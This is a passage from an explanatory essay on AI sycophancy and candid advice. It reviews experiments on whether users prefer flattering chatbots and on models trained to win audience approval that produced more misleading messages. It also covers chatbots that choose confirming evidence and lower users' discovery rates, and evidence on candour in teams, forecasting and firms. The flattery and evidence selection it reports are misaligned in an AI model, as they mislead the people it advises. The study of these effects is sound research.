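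If users correct for flattery in this way, flattering advisers do less harm to the firms that rely on them, and those firms are at less of a disadvantage when competing on results. A newly candid adviser could even mislead the manager at first, because she would hear 18 and still plan for 22. Its candour would help her only once she had learned to trust it, through experience or its reputation. Knowing an adviser's usual slant lets her adjust a number, but it doesn't help her recover a fact the adviser left out, such as a rival's plan to open across the street.

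After each conversation, participants rated the chatbot and said whether they wanted the same one or a different one for a later task. They rated the more flattering version 0.07 points lower for usefulness and 0.03 points lower for enjoyment on five-point scales. Overall, about 65% wanted the same chatbot again. The share was 1.5 percentage points lower for the more flattering version, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Using GPT-5.2 instead of the older GPT-4o raised the share by 5.6 points. For this kind of task, a developer would apparently gain more users by improving its model than by making it more flattering.

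The experiment had no version that flattered less than an ordinary chatbot, so it shows that people didn't want more flattery than they already get, but not that they want candour. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that companies may already supply about the amount of flattery that users like best.

They also looked for signs that competition is making models more flattering over time. They sent the opening messages from their experiment, one for each leaning in each task, to 102 other models from 17 companies, including recent ones such as Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Every model raised more considerations for the user's leaning than against it. About three-quarters flattered less than the experiment's ordinary chatbot, and none came close to the more flattering version. The earliest models flattered somewhat less than later ones, but there has been no significant trend since 2024 (an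 estimated fall of 0.24 percentage points a year).

This flat trend is evidence against a simple race to flatter, although flattery hasn't declined either. The data cover only first replies to questions about economic decisions, and a model could behave differently an hour into a conversation about a marriage. About 27% of replies contained no considerations on either side, and the researchers scored these as balanced, which would make the models look more alike than they are. The trend would also be flat if companies had already reached the level of flattery that users prefer and stopped there.

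### Why the studies disagree

The three main studies differ in what people discussed and in which advisers they could compare.

| Study | What people discussed | Advisers compared | Which people favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Quarrels, real and imagined | Approving and disapproving | Approving (13% more inclined to return) |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Personal dilemmas | Flattering, neutral and challenging | Flattering (54.6% of choices) |
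| Conlon and Schwardmann | 30 decision tasks, most of them paid | Ordinary and more flattering | Ordinary (by 1.5 percentage points) |

The choice of advisers probably explains much of the disagreement. In the live conversations about quarrels, the approving AI endorsed users about as often as leading commercial models did when given the same conversations. It was therefore close to an ordinary chatbot, and people preferred it to a harsher one. In the decision tasks, people preferred an ordinary chatbot to a more flattering one. All of these results would follow if people like an AI more as it becomes more flattering, up to roughly the level of today's products, and like it less beyond that.

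The Korean article *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* ("It is people who choose the AI that agrees"; Lee, 2026) describes a study by Hall and Hart in which 438 people discussed a relationship problem with a validating chatbot, a challenging one or an unmodified popular one. People liked the validating chatbot more than the challenging one and were keener to use it again. Those who used the challenging chatbot felt they had learned more, and they wrote longer and more thoughtful messages. The unmodified chatbot had nearly the same effects as the validating one.

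The subject also matters, though it is hard to say how much. A participant who estimates a tax bill within $500 of the right answer earns money, but nobody pays participants for judging a quarrel fairly. In the decision tasks, participants were more eager to consult AI when there was a right answer than when the choice was moral. Yet the ordinary chatbot made choices converge about as much in moral tasks as in others. This seems to suggest that subject alone doesn't explain the results, but a person's self-image is much less at stake in giving money to an anonymous stranger than in deciding whether to apologize to a sister.

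Politics may be an intermediate case. According to Conlon and Schwardmann, Rathje and colleagues (2025) tested conversations about four highly polarized issues. Standard models did not change people's attitudes, but models instructed to agree or disagree sometimes did. Similarly, in the decision tasks, only flattery beyond the ordinary level did noticeable damage.

Trust may depend on the form flattery takes. Sun and Wang (2026), whose work Conlon and Schwardmann also summarize, had people discuss self-driving cars with an AI. When the AI agreed with people without complimenting them, they trusted it more, though their attitudes toward the cars stayed largely the same. If this holds for other topics, users who dislike obvious praise may still reward an AI that agrees with them. A company that responded to complaints by removing the compliments could then leave the agreement, the more harmful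 part of the flattery, in place and gain trust by doing so.

A third difference is between what people say and what they do, and neither kind of study tested a decision close to paying for a monthly subscription. The studies of personal dilemmas asked participants which adviser they would use again, and nothing depended on the answer. In the decision tasks, the choice could affect a later conversation, but only for a randomly selected 1% of participants, so the incentive to answer carefully was weak. Those participants also chose between the same chatbot and an unknown one that would have had a different underlying model as well as different instructions.

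People can also like an adviser without its advice affecting what they do. In the lottery experiment by Maier and colleagues, participants rated the AI far above human advisers, but they donated similar amounts with or without advice. They gave an average of £26 after talking to the AI, £28 after talking to a person and £30 with no advice, and the differences could be due to chance. An adviser could therefore win customers by agreeing with them while changing few of their decisions, and there would then be few differences in results for competition to reward.

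Companies can observe real behaviour through A/B tests, in which random groups of users receive different versions of a product. A more basic gap is that none of the published experiments showed people that an adviser had misled them and then let them decide whether to go back to it. Candour should have its best chance of winning users in that situation. A simple experiment would let people choose an adviser for a series of paid forecasts and show them the outcome of each before they chose again. If they moved to the candid adviser after a few costly errors, better feedback would be enough to make competition reward candour. If they stayed with the flattering one, the demand for comfort would be harder to overcome.

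### Training models to win over an audience

Users' preferences shape models only if developers train on them. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested the effects of such training in three competitive settings, with models writing sales pitches for products, campaign statements for political candidates, and social media posts about news stories. Persuasion differs from personal advice, but the training process is much like the one that can teach an AI adviser to flatter.

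The researchers used two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. For each product, candidate or story, each model wrote two versions of its message. GPT-4o-mini, an inexpensive OpenAI model, then played 20 people with different life stories, who each commented on both messages and picked one. The researchers trained the model to produce more messages like the one the majority picked. In a second method, they also trained it to predict the audience's comments, which gave it information about why a message had won.

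The table gives the results of the second method on new products, candidates and stories. The win rate is how often the audience chose the trained model's message over the untrained model's, so 50% would mean no improvement. The last column gives the share of messages that GPT-4o judged to contain false or misleading claims.

| Setting and model | Win rate after training | Misleading messages, before and after |
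|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% to 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% to 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% to 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% to 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% to 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% to 5.5% |

Misleading claims became more common in five of the six cases, even though the models were told to stay truthful. The exception was Llama's social media posts, which became more popular and less misleading. Populist language in campaign statements and encouragement of unsafe behaviour in social media posts also increased.

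The paper's summary makes the trade-off look sharper than the detailed results do. It reports that disinformation on social media rose by 188.6%, which is correct for Qwen, but the rise was from 17 posts in a thousand to 48. It also pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing. Both figures are for Llama, but they come from different training methods. The method that produced the 6.3-point gain in sales increased deceptive marketing by 5.7%, while the method that increased it by 14% produced a 5.9-point gain.

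Deception also seems to explain little of the success. Training added about three misleading pitches per thousand to Llama's sales messages. Even if each of these won a comparison it would otherwise have had an even chance of winning, together they would account for less than 0.2 percentage points of the 5.9-point gain in win rate. For Qwen's social media posts, the same calculation gives at most 1.6 points of a 7.5-point gain. Most of the gain must have come from something else, such as livelier writing or exaggeration too mild for GPT-4o to flag.

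If so, a company could filter out the plainly misleading messages and keep most of its gains. In this experiment, dishonesty looks more like a by-product of careless training than the requirement for winning that the name "Moloch's Bargain" suggests. It still matters, because a company that measured only its win rate would have no reason to notice it. Milder exaggeration could also be harder to filter out and may account for more of the gain.

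El and Zou checked one of their results with real people. Participants compared pairs of product descriptions, one by the trained version of Llama and one by the untrained version, and said which would make them more likely to buy. They chose the trained version's description in 520 of 925 cases (56%), almost exactly the rate in the simulation. The simulated audience therefore predicted people's first impressions of sales pitches well. It is unknown whether it did so for elections and social media, where real voters and readers may react to misleading claims quite differently from an AI playing them.

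The simulated customers also couldn't punish dishonesty in most of the ways real customers can. They saw only the pitches, so they couldn't check claims against the facts about the product. They never received what they had bought, and they couldn't return it, write a review or avoid the seller next time. Rival sellers couldn't expose false claims either. The training therefore rewarded only approval at first sight, which makes it more like a thumbs-up button than a market with repeat customers. Adding a second round of purchases, in which customers remembered how the first product had turned out, would show how much of the extra deception remains when buyers can learn from results.

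## Experiments on whether candour improves decisions

People can dislike an objection and still make a better decision after hearing it. Psychologists studied disagreement in groups long before chatbots, and their experiments mostly show that groups choose better when members say what they know. Surveys of working teams are less encouraging, partly because they measure quarrels along with candour. One newer experiment with AI advisers found that people discovered more with a chatbot that ignored their guesses than with an ordinary one.

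### Groups that discuss only what everyone knows

Suppose three managers of the clinic chain are choosing between two sites. The first site has four advantages, and all three managers know all four. The second has six, but each manager knows only two of them, and no two managers know the same ones. Each manager sees four advantages against two and prefers the first site. If they pooled what they know, they would choose the second. Psychologists call this a hidden profile, and groups often miss the better option because they spend the discussion on facts that everyone already knows.

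Postmes, Spears and Cihangir (2001), in *Quality of decision making and group norms*, established a norm of consensus in some groups and a norm of critical thought in others, then gave them a problem of this type. In both experiments, only the critical norm improved decisions. Groups with the consensus norm valued the information that everyone shared more highly, and how a group valued information predicted its decision. In the second experiment, the norm made no difference to people who decided individually. So the critical norm seems to work by changing how members treat one another's information, rather than by making each of them think harder.

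A candid AI adviser that each manager consulted alone would still recommend the first site, because it would be given the same four advantages against two. A flattering adviser would make things worse, because the managers would arrive at the meeting with three separate confirmations of the same mistake. An adviser given all three managers' notes could find the better site.

Dissent can help a group even when the dissenter is wrong. In *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006) had groups of three choose among job candidates. Groups whose members all started out favouring the same wrong candidate hardly ever found the best one. Groups that started out divided did better, even when no member had favoured the best candidate, because they discussed the choice more intensively and brought out more of the facts.

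### Sincere dissent and assigned dissent

Organizations that worry about too much agreement sometimes ask one member to play devil's advocate. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes an experiment in which the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues compared this practice with sincere dissent. Each participant discussed a compensation case with three other people, whose arguments the researchers had written in advance. Two of the three agreed with the participant that the award should be low. The third also agreed in some groups but argued for a high award in others. Some participants who heard this dissent believed it was the person's real opinion, while others believed the experimenter had asked for it, but the arguments were identical.

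Afterwards, participants wrote down their thoughts about the case. The devil's advocate mostly led them to think of more support for the view they already held, whereas sincere dissent led them to consider the case more broadly. Because this measured thoughts rather than decisions, a later experiment measured the number and quality of the solutions people proposed. It also varied whether people knew what the devil's advocate really believed. People who heard the sincere dissenter again did better than those who heard any version of the devil's advocate.

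The form of assigned dissent matters too. Stone, Sivitanides and Magro gave 25 groups a complicated planning task in *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*. Some groups used a devil's advocate, who criticizes a plan, and others used dialectical inquiry, in which a plan competes with another built on opposite assumptions. The groups with a devil's advocate produced better assumptions but took longer to finish.

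When a manager tells an AI model to "find the flaws in this plan", the model acts as a devil's advocate, since it would have found flaws in any plan. A candid adviser's objection is more informative because the adviser would have approved a good plan. But if managers suspect that the developer trained the model to be contrary, they may dismiss its objections as they would a devil's advocate's. Researchers could test this by giving groups the same AI objection and telling half of them that the model had reached its own verdict and the other half that someone had instructed it to object. If the first half reconsidered their plans more, a company would do better to buy an adviser with a known record of both approving plans and objecting to them than to add a critic to every meeting.

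### Conflict, safety and cohesion in working teams

Most of these experiments put strangers together for a short time. Surveys cover teams that work together for months, and meta-analyses combine many such surveys to estimate an average correlation. A correlation of 1 means two measures rise together perfectly, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means one always falls as the other rises.

| What the surveys measured | Average correlation with team performance |
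|---|---|
| Psychological safety | 0.29 |
| Disagreement about the task | −0.09 |
| Personal friction | −0.28 |
| Disagreement about how to organize the work | −0.33 |
| Struggles over status | −0.38 |

The four figures for conflict come from *The Paradox of Team Conflict Revisited*, by Yuan, Yin and Sun. The figure for disagreement about the task bears most directly on candour, and estimates of it have varied. De Dreu and Weingart (2003), in *Task versus relationship conflict, team performance, and team member satisfaction*, estimated a correlation of −0.23 from 25 samples. De Wit, Greer and Jehn (2012) estimated −0.01 from 95 samples, which persuaded many researchers that such disagreement was harmless on average. Yuan and colleagues used about twice as many samples and found a small negative correlation, with a margin of error that excludes zero.

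Yuan and colleagues estimate that the true correlation varies widely around this average, with a standard deviation of 0.30 between situations. If it follows a bell curve, more disagreement about the task goes with better performance in almost four in ten situations. The correlation is more negative in larger teams, in production and service work, and where arguments about the task tend to come with personal friction.

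The wording of survey questions also makes a large difference. Most surveys refer to "conflict" and "disagreements" over the work, but one newer questionnaire refers to debates and discussions. Its correlations with performance are higher by about 0.29, apparently enough to make the average positive. It is also hard to separate cause from effect in these surveys, because a failing project can itself cause arguments. Studies that measured conflict and performance at different times found a weaker negative relation than those that measured both at once. These results are therefore poor evidence that candour harms teams, though they suggest that managers shouldn't encourage argument for its own sake.

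Psychological safety is the shared belief that members can admit mistakes, ask for help or disagree without suffering for it. The figure in the table comes from 33 samples with about 2,800 groups. Groups that feel safe also share more information (a correlation of 0.50) and show more learning behaviour (0.52). General goodwill may explain some of these results. Among individuals, the correlation between safety and task performance is 0.40 when someone rates the performance but only 0.07 when it is measured objectively. The studies of groups show no such gap between rated and objective performance.

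Cohesion, meaning members' commitment to one another and to their shared aims, is also associated with better performance. Mullen and Copper's *The Relation Between Group Cohesiveness and Performance* found a small but reliable effect, which was weaker where experimenters had created the cohesion than where researchers had measured it in existing groups. This suggests that success also makes teams cohesive. In *Cohesion and performance in groups*, Beal, Cohen and colleagues (2003) found that cohesion correlates more strongly with how people behave than with the outcomes they achieve, and more strongly with efficiency than with effectiveness. We would expect this if cohesion helps people carry out a plan more than it helps them choose a good one.

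Cohesion can work against candour when admitting a mistake would embarrass the group. In an experiment reported in *Threat, Cohesion, and Group Effectiveness*, Turner, Pratkanis and colleagues produced poor group decisions by both making groups cohesive and threatening their members' self-esteem. A chain whose founders have staked their reputation on expansion would resemble those groups. Turner and colleagues note that experiments have otherwise given only weak support to groupthink, the theory that close-knit groups suppress doubts and so decide badly.

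Cohesion and candour can also support each other. People who trust their colleagues' commitment are less likely to take criticism of a plan as a personal attack, so disagreement is less likely to turn into conflict. Cohesive groups also tend to enforce their norms, so if critical thought is the norm, members feel pressure to speak up. A warm and candid AI adviser might help by raising the first objection so that no member has to risk seeming disloyal, though someone would still have to take the objection seriously.

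### A tournament with a score for accuracy

From 2011 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, a US government research agency, sponsored a tournament in which five university-based teams forecast world events, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012. The Good Judgment Project, which had recruited thousands of volunteers with university degrees, won. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) reports the experiments the project ran during the first two years, using 199 questions.

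The measure of accuracy was the Brier score. For a question with two possible outcomes, it is:

score = (*f* − *o*)² + ((1 − *f*) − (1 − *o*))² = 2(*f* − *o*)²

Here *f* is the stated probability that the event will happen, and *o* is 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 90% scores 0.02 if the event happens and 1.62 if it doesn't, while a forecast of 50% scores 0.5 either way.

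Forecasters do best on this measure by stating what they believe. If the true probability is *p*, a forecast of *f* worsens the expected score by 2(*f* − *p*)². The plan for four clinics had a 30% chance of success, so an honest forecast would score 0.42 on average. A flattering forecast of 60% would score 0.60, and one of 80% would score 0.92. Forecasters received the same payment regardless of accuracy, but the project published the best scores on leader boards. Unlike the employee in Prendergast's model, they had nothing to gain by guessing a superior's opinion.

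Mellers and colleagues randomly assigned forecasters to work alone or in online teams, where they exchanged evidence and criticized one another's reasoning. They also randomly assigned some forecasters to receive about 45 minutes of training in probability, which taught them to start from how often similar events had happened, average several estimates and watch for overconfidence. For the second year, the researchers also put the top 2% of first-year forecasters, whom they called superforecasters, into elite teams. The table gives average second-year Brier scores for questions that stayed open for at least a month, grouped by when people made their forecasts.

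| Forecasters | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Alone, trained | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| In teams, untrained | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| In teams, trained | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

Teamwork helped more than training. In the first year, some people worked alone but could see how others' forecasts were distributed. They did better than people who couldn't see this and worse than teams, so exchanging reasons seems to help more than seeing the numbers alone. But candour doesn't explain all of the teams' advantage, because team members also motivated one another and the project gave them extra instruction in explaining forecasts and offering constructive criticism. The superforecasters' advantage likewise came from a combination of talent, capable teammates and hard work. They made 7.8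 forecasts per question, compared with 1.6 in ordinary teams.

The project then combined individual forecasts, giving some forecasters more weight than others and discounting older forecasts. It also moved the combined forecast further from 50%. If several people have different evidence and each arrives at 70%, their combined evidence usually justifies more than 70%. Squaring the odds, for example, turns 70% into 84%. *Forecasting Tournaments*, a summary of the project's methods, lists these adjustments as one of four things that let the project beat a simple average of the crowd. The other three were training, incentives for rigorous thinking and the elite teams.

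A single outcome can be a misleading test of forecasting skill. In September 2011 the tournament asked whether a clash involving government forces would kill at least one civilian in the South or East China Sea by the end of the year. The best forecasters sensibly started at about 20% and lowered the figure as the months passed. In December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams scored 1.44 on the question, worse than the 1.31 of untrained people working alone, so anyone who judged forecasters by that question would have picked the wrong ones. Differences in skill become visible over many questions. In *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015) found consistent differences among 743 people who had together made more than 150,000 forecasts. An organization could identify good advisers in the same way, but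 only if it recorded and checked their forecasts.

### An adviser that chooses its examples to fit

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, show mathematically how an adviser that flatters by choosing which facts to mention can mislead even someone who reasons perfectly. Suppose a person has some initial evidence *d*₀, forms a tentative hypothesis and tells it to an adviser. An unbiased adviser replies with an example drawn from the world, and as such examples accumulate, the person's beliefs approach the truth. A flattering adviser draws its example *d*₁ as if the person's hypothesis were true. If the person takes the example for an unbiased one, then on average:

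average of *p*(*h* | *d*₀, *d*₁) = *p*(*h* | *d*₀)

The left side is the probability people give to a hypothesis *h* after the example, averaged over the hypotheses they might have stated and the examples they might have received. It equals the probability they gave *h* beforehand, so people as a whole learn nothing. But each person becomes more confident in the hypothesis they first stated.

For example, suppose that four in five new clinics fill slowly, but managers think it equally likely that four in five fill quickly. Each manager hears about five past openings. An unbiased adviser would typically mention four slow ones and one quick one, which would make a manager 98% sure that most clinics fill slowly. A flattering adviser also mentions only real openings, but it first asks for the manager's guess and picks examples that match it. Managers who guess that clinics fill quickly hear about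 four quick openings and one slow one, and become 98% sure of their wrong guess. If half the managers guess each way, their average belief remains at 50%.

Batista and Griffiths tested the idea with a version of a classic puzzle. They showed 557 people the numbers 2, 4, 6 and asked them to work out the rule behind the sequence, which was simply that all three numbers must be even. In each of three rounds, participants stated a hypothesis and how confident they were in it, and a chatbot based on GPT-5.1 supplied further sequences. There were five versions of the chatbot:

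| How the chatbot chose sequences | Share who found the rule | Average change in confidence (100-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| At random from those that fit the rule | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the user's hypothesis | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| No instructions, but told to praise the user | 11.8% | not reported |
| To confirm the user's hypothesis | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No instructions (ordinary chatbot) | 5.9% | +5.4 |

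People with the ordinary chatbot found the rule only a fifth as often as those who saw random sequences, yet they became more confident. Someone who thought the numbers had to rise by two might see 8, 10, 12 and think it confirmed the guess, although the sequence fits the real rule as well. The chatbot told to praise users did no more harm than the ordinary one, so the harm seems to come from the choice of evidence rather than from compliments.

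Contradicting people's ideas was less effective than showing them random sequences that ignored those ideas. A sequence such as 2, 8, 14 rules out "rises by two" but not "even numbers in rising order", whereas random sequences can rule out several wrong ideas at once. The result supports the view that a contrarian adviser is no substitute for a candid one. The gap in discovery between the confirming and contradicting versions could be due to chance, but the gap between random sequences and the ordinary chatbot is far too large for that.

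People also seem to have disliked the random sequences. About 16% of those who received them gave no final confidence rating, compared with 2% of those whose chatbot confirmed their ideas. These dropouts can't explain the main result, because the discovery rate would still be about 25% if none of them had found the rule. But they suggest that the most informative adviser could lose users by showing them that they don't yet know the answer, which is also how it helps them.

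The puzzle is abstract, the median participant spent about five minutes on it, and all the versions used the same underlying model. Nobody worked without AI, so the experiment doesn't show that an ordinary chatbot is worse than no adviser. In Conlon and Schwardmann's paid tasks, an ordinary chatbot slightly reduced people's errors. The mathematical argument assumes that people don't realize the adviser is choosing examples to suit them. A manager who knew this could ask about all the past openings instead.

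### What it costs to bend a good forecast

Distorting an adviser's answer does more harm when the original answer was good, and AI forecasts have become very good. Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs regular contests between AI systems and professional forecasters. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best AI systems by an average of 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The professionals had led by 9 to 20 points in four contests from mid-2024 to mid-2025, and by 1.25 points in spring 2026. Four of the ten professionals still ranked above every individual AI system. A team of all 274 AI systems trailed the professionals by 12 points, so it matters to choose AI advisers, like human ones, by their record.

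A second comparison supports this. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* compares AI systems with forecasts that superforecasters made in 2024, and has to extrapolate to newer questions. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the result in *Not So Fast*. It argues that AI systems overreact to salient news and says it hasn't found them equal to superforecasters in its client work. The company has a financial interest in the answer and describes its sample as small. It also says that Metaculus's professional forecasters lead "by a large margin", a claim that the two contests of 2026 no longer support.

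The Brier score gives a rough estimate of how much flattery would reduce a forecast's accuracy. Adding 20 percentage points to a well-calibrated forecast, one whose probabilities match how often events happen, worsens the expected score by 0.08. In the middle weeks of the tournament's second year, superforecasters beat trained teams by 0.09. If an AI adviser forecasts as well as a superforecaster, a 20-point shift toward the user's hopes would therefore remove nearly all of its advantage over a trained team. A 10-point shift would worsen the score by only 0.02. A company could measure the shift much as Isley and colleagues measured deference, by asking for the same forecast with and without the manager's hopes in the question. It could then score both answers when the result is known.

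## Records of firms: do accurate and open companies do better?

Companies are not scored for accuracy as forecasters in a tournament are, and their profits and losses depend on much besides accuracy. To look for the effects of accuracy and openness, researchers measure how well a firm forecasts, or how freely its people report problems, and then follow its profits, lawsuits or changes of leadership. Most of these records predate AI advisers, so they are evidence about whether accuracy and openness help a firm, not about whether an AI model would provide them.

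### Forecasts of growth and later profits

Every winter the Japanese government asks companies listed on the Tokyo and Nagoya stock exchanges to forecast national economic growth, and about 40% reply. In *Firm Performance and Macro Forecast Accuracy*, Tanaka, Bloom and colleagues (2018) matched 25 years of these replies with company accounts. Their main analysis covers 2,081 firms. All the firms were forecasting the same number, so none could look accurate merely because its own sales were steady and easy to predict.

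Each percentage point of error in a firm's forecast was associated with profits about 8% lower in the year the forecast covered. The figure was about 10% for optimistic errors and 6% for pessimistic ones, though the difference could be due to chance. Productivity, meaning the output a firm gets from a given amount of labour, capital and materials, was also lower, by 0.54% per point in the paper's text and 0.69% in its table. Only optimistic errors were clearly linked to productivity.

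Tanaka and colleagues attribute the losses to hiring and investment. When a firm's forecast of economic growth was one percentage point higher, its employment grew by an extra 0.24 percentage points and its investment by an extra 2.4. These adjustments look too small to account for the whole loss. Suppose a firm earns 4% of sales as profit and spends 20% of sales on wages and 5% on investment. If it overestimates economic growth by a point, the extra hiring and investment come to about 0.17% of sales. Even if the firm wasted all of that at once, its profit would fall by only about 4%. Firms that misjudge the national economy probably make other mistakes too, for instance about demand for their own products.

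The main rival explanation is that good managers both forecast well and run profitable firms. British data in *Do Well Managed Firms Make Better Forecasts?* are consistent with this, showing that better-managed firms forecast more accurately and seem to know that they do. Good management also raises performance directly. In an experiment published in 2013, Nicholas Bloom and other economists gave free consulting to randomly chosen textile plants in India, and the plants' productivity rose by 17% in the first year.

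Tanaka and colleagues compared each firm with itself in other years, so lasting differences in management should cancel out. They also reasoned that if forecast errors merely reflected poor management, a firm's average error over the previous five years should predict its profits better than its latest error does. Only the latest error predicted profits. But the estimate for the five-year average is too imprecise to rule out a large effect. A temporary upheaval, such as a boardroom feud, could also worsen a firm's forecasts and its profits in the same year.

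Among firms that didn't export, those whose share prices reacted strongly to news about economic growth lost about three times as much profit, in yen, per point of error as those whose prices reacted weakly. This is better evidence that accuracy itself matters, because general mismanagement should have hurt both groups.

Pessimism may be less costly than the Japanese figures suggest. Tanaka and colleagues cite a German study by Massenot and Pettinicchi in which over-optimistic firms later reported lower profits but over-pessimistic firms reported higher ones. The German firms were forecasting their own business, so good luck would have raised a firm's profits and also made its earlier forecast look pessimistic.

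Competition can favour accurate firms only if they stay more accurate than their rivals year after year. The lasting differences in the Japanese data are small. Older, larger and more productive firms forecast better, as do firms in which banks hold more of the shares. But a firm 50 years older than another has a forecast error only about 0.05 percentage points smaller, which would be worth 0.4% of profit at the rate above. Tanaka and colleagues mention in a footnote that older firms may be more accurate because accurate firms survive longer. If so, 50 years of selection has improved accuracy only slightly, at least in this kind of forecast.

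In *Rationalizing Firm Forecasts*, Bloom, Codreanu and Fletcher (2025) found that firms' forecasts were poor, too optimistic and too certain, and experimentally tested ways to improve them. Getting firms to use more data made their forecasts less erratic and reduced their excess certainty, while stronger incentives reduced the optimism. Both treatments moderately improved accuracy. Efforts to improve forecasting skill or contingent thinking (reasoning through what would follow if things turned out differently) had no effect.

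An AI adviser with access to a company's sales records would be a cheap way to get managers to use more data. Incentives reduced optimism, which also suggests that some of it is a habit people can drop when they have a reason to. But these experiments concern the quality of forecasts. The evidence linking better forecasts to higher profits still comes from records of firms whose accuracy was not randomly assigned.

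### Chief executives who hear too much praise

Forecasts can be wrong for reasons other than flattery, but Park, Westphal and Stern (2011) measured flattery directly in *Set up for a Fall*. In 2001 they surveyed chief executives of American public companies with sales above $100 million, along with other executives and directors who dealt with them. The final sample included 451 chief executives. They asked the other executives and directors how often in the past year they had slightly exaggerated the chief executive's insight on a strategic issue, and how often they had agreed with a view they didn't fully share. On average, they reported exaggerating 3.6 times and agreeing 3.3 times.

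Park and colleagues measured overconfidence by how much higher chief executives rated their own strategic judgment and leadership than others rated them. They tracked changes in strategy over two years through each company's product range, borrowing, and spending in areas such as research and advertising. Chief executives who received more flattery were more overconfident, and the overconfident ones changed strategy less when the company was doing badly. Companies that changed less tended to keep performing badly. The correlations are modest, at 0.24 between flattery and overconfidence and −0.29 between flattery and later strategic change.

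Colleagues gave the flattered chief executives negative information about performance, competitors and the execution of plans roughly as often as they gave it to anyone else. Park and colleagues think that overconfident leaders blame such news on the economy or on subordinates' mistakes. As in Bénabou's model of groupthink, a candid AI adviser might change little if it only repeated the bad news. It would have to tell the chief executive that the strategy was a likely cause of the problems.

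The flatterers were mainly directors and executives of other companies, not subordinates. Earlier research by two of the three authors had found that flattering a chief executive helps people get recommended for board seats. A company that trained its own staff to speak frankly would not stop most of this flattery.

How much colleagues flattered a chief executive was unrelated to how they rated the executive's ability, which is evidence against the explanation that weak leaders attract more flattery. The results also held when Park and colleagues accounted for earlier overconfidence, which might invite praise, in the 313 cases where they could. It is harder to rule out that companies able to change course were healthier to begin with. The study also counts any change of strategy as a response to poor performance, though some companies may have been right to wait.

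At poorly performing companies, an increase in flattery of one standard deviation was associated with a 64% higher estimated likelihood of the chief executive's dismissal. The estimate combines four correlations (from flattery to overconfidence, to persistence, to poor results, to dismissal), so it is much less certain than it sounds. If it is roughly right, boards remove leaders for poor results faster than bankruptcy removes firms. But dismissal removes only the flattered chief executive, and the successor may inherit the same admirers or the same AI adviser.

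Research on overconfident executives in general is less consistent. Kowalzick, Ahrens and colleagues (2023), in *Overconfident CEOs in Dire Straits*, call the evidence on performance inconclusive and argue that overconfidence can help or hinder a company that needs to recover. George Mason University's *The Ups and Downs of Managerial Overconfidence* (2022) describes a study of financially troubled companies between 2005 and 2013. Those with overconfident top executives were more likely to get a going-concern opinion, an auditor's warning that a company may not survive. The researcher inferred overconfidence from how long executives held stock options they could have cashed in. The result is weak evidence about healthy companies, where the same boldness might help.

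### Employees who report problems

Since 2002 American law has required public companies to give employees a way to report wrongdoing internally. Having a hotline is therefore weak evidence of a company's openness, but use of the hotlines varies widely. Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, analysed nearly two million reports from more than 1,000 companies, using data from NAVEX Global, the largest provider of such hotlines. About 55% of the reports concerned personnel matters such as harassment or discrimination. Only 0.7% concerned accounting, the problem that prompted the law.

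Companies with more internal whistleblowing reports had fewer and smaller government fines and major lawsuits. *Internal Whistleblowing’s Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018), by the same two researchers, gives effect sizes from an earlier version of the study. A one-standard-deviation increase in hotline use was associated with 3.9% fewer pending lawsuits and 8.9% lower settlements in the following year, and with 6.9% fewer lawsuits and 20.4% lower settlements over three years.

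A company with more wrongdoing should have both more reports and more lawsuits, so differences in wrongdoing would tend to make the benefit of reporting look smaller than it is. Good management is again harder to rule out as an explanation for fewer lawsuits. Companies that used their hotlines actively were also more profitable, and those with weak corporate governance used them less. Staff who trust their managers may report more problems and also have fewer reasons to sue. Nobody has yet assigned hotline campaigns to companies at random, though a large company could do this among its own branches.

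In an article republished by NAVEX Global (2018), which sells hotlines and so has an interest in the matter, the researchers say that many leadership teams nevertheless described zero reports as a "goal". A company can easily reach that goal by not telling staff that the hotline exists. In a 2014 survey the researchers cite, nearly 30% of managers said their company actively discouraged whistleblowing.

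Some of the reluctance is rational. Stubben and Welch note that managers may see the system as a digital paper trail that opposing lawyers could obtain. Conversations with an AI adviser leave a similar trail. If a manager overrules a written warning and the project then injures someone, the warning becomes evidence. A company's lawyers could have reason to prefer an adviser that warns less often, even when its engineers want more warnings.

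The savings may also be too small to affect which companies grow. A company that pays $10 million in settlements over three years would save about $2 million, which makes little difference to a firm with $1 billion in sales. Frank reporting could matter far more where it prevents a rare disaster, but an average over ordinary lawsuits doesn't measure how often that happens.

### Accurate forecasts that companies gave up

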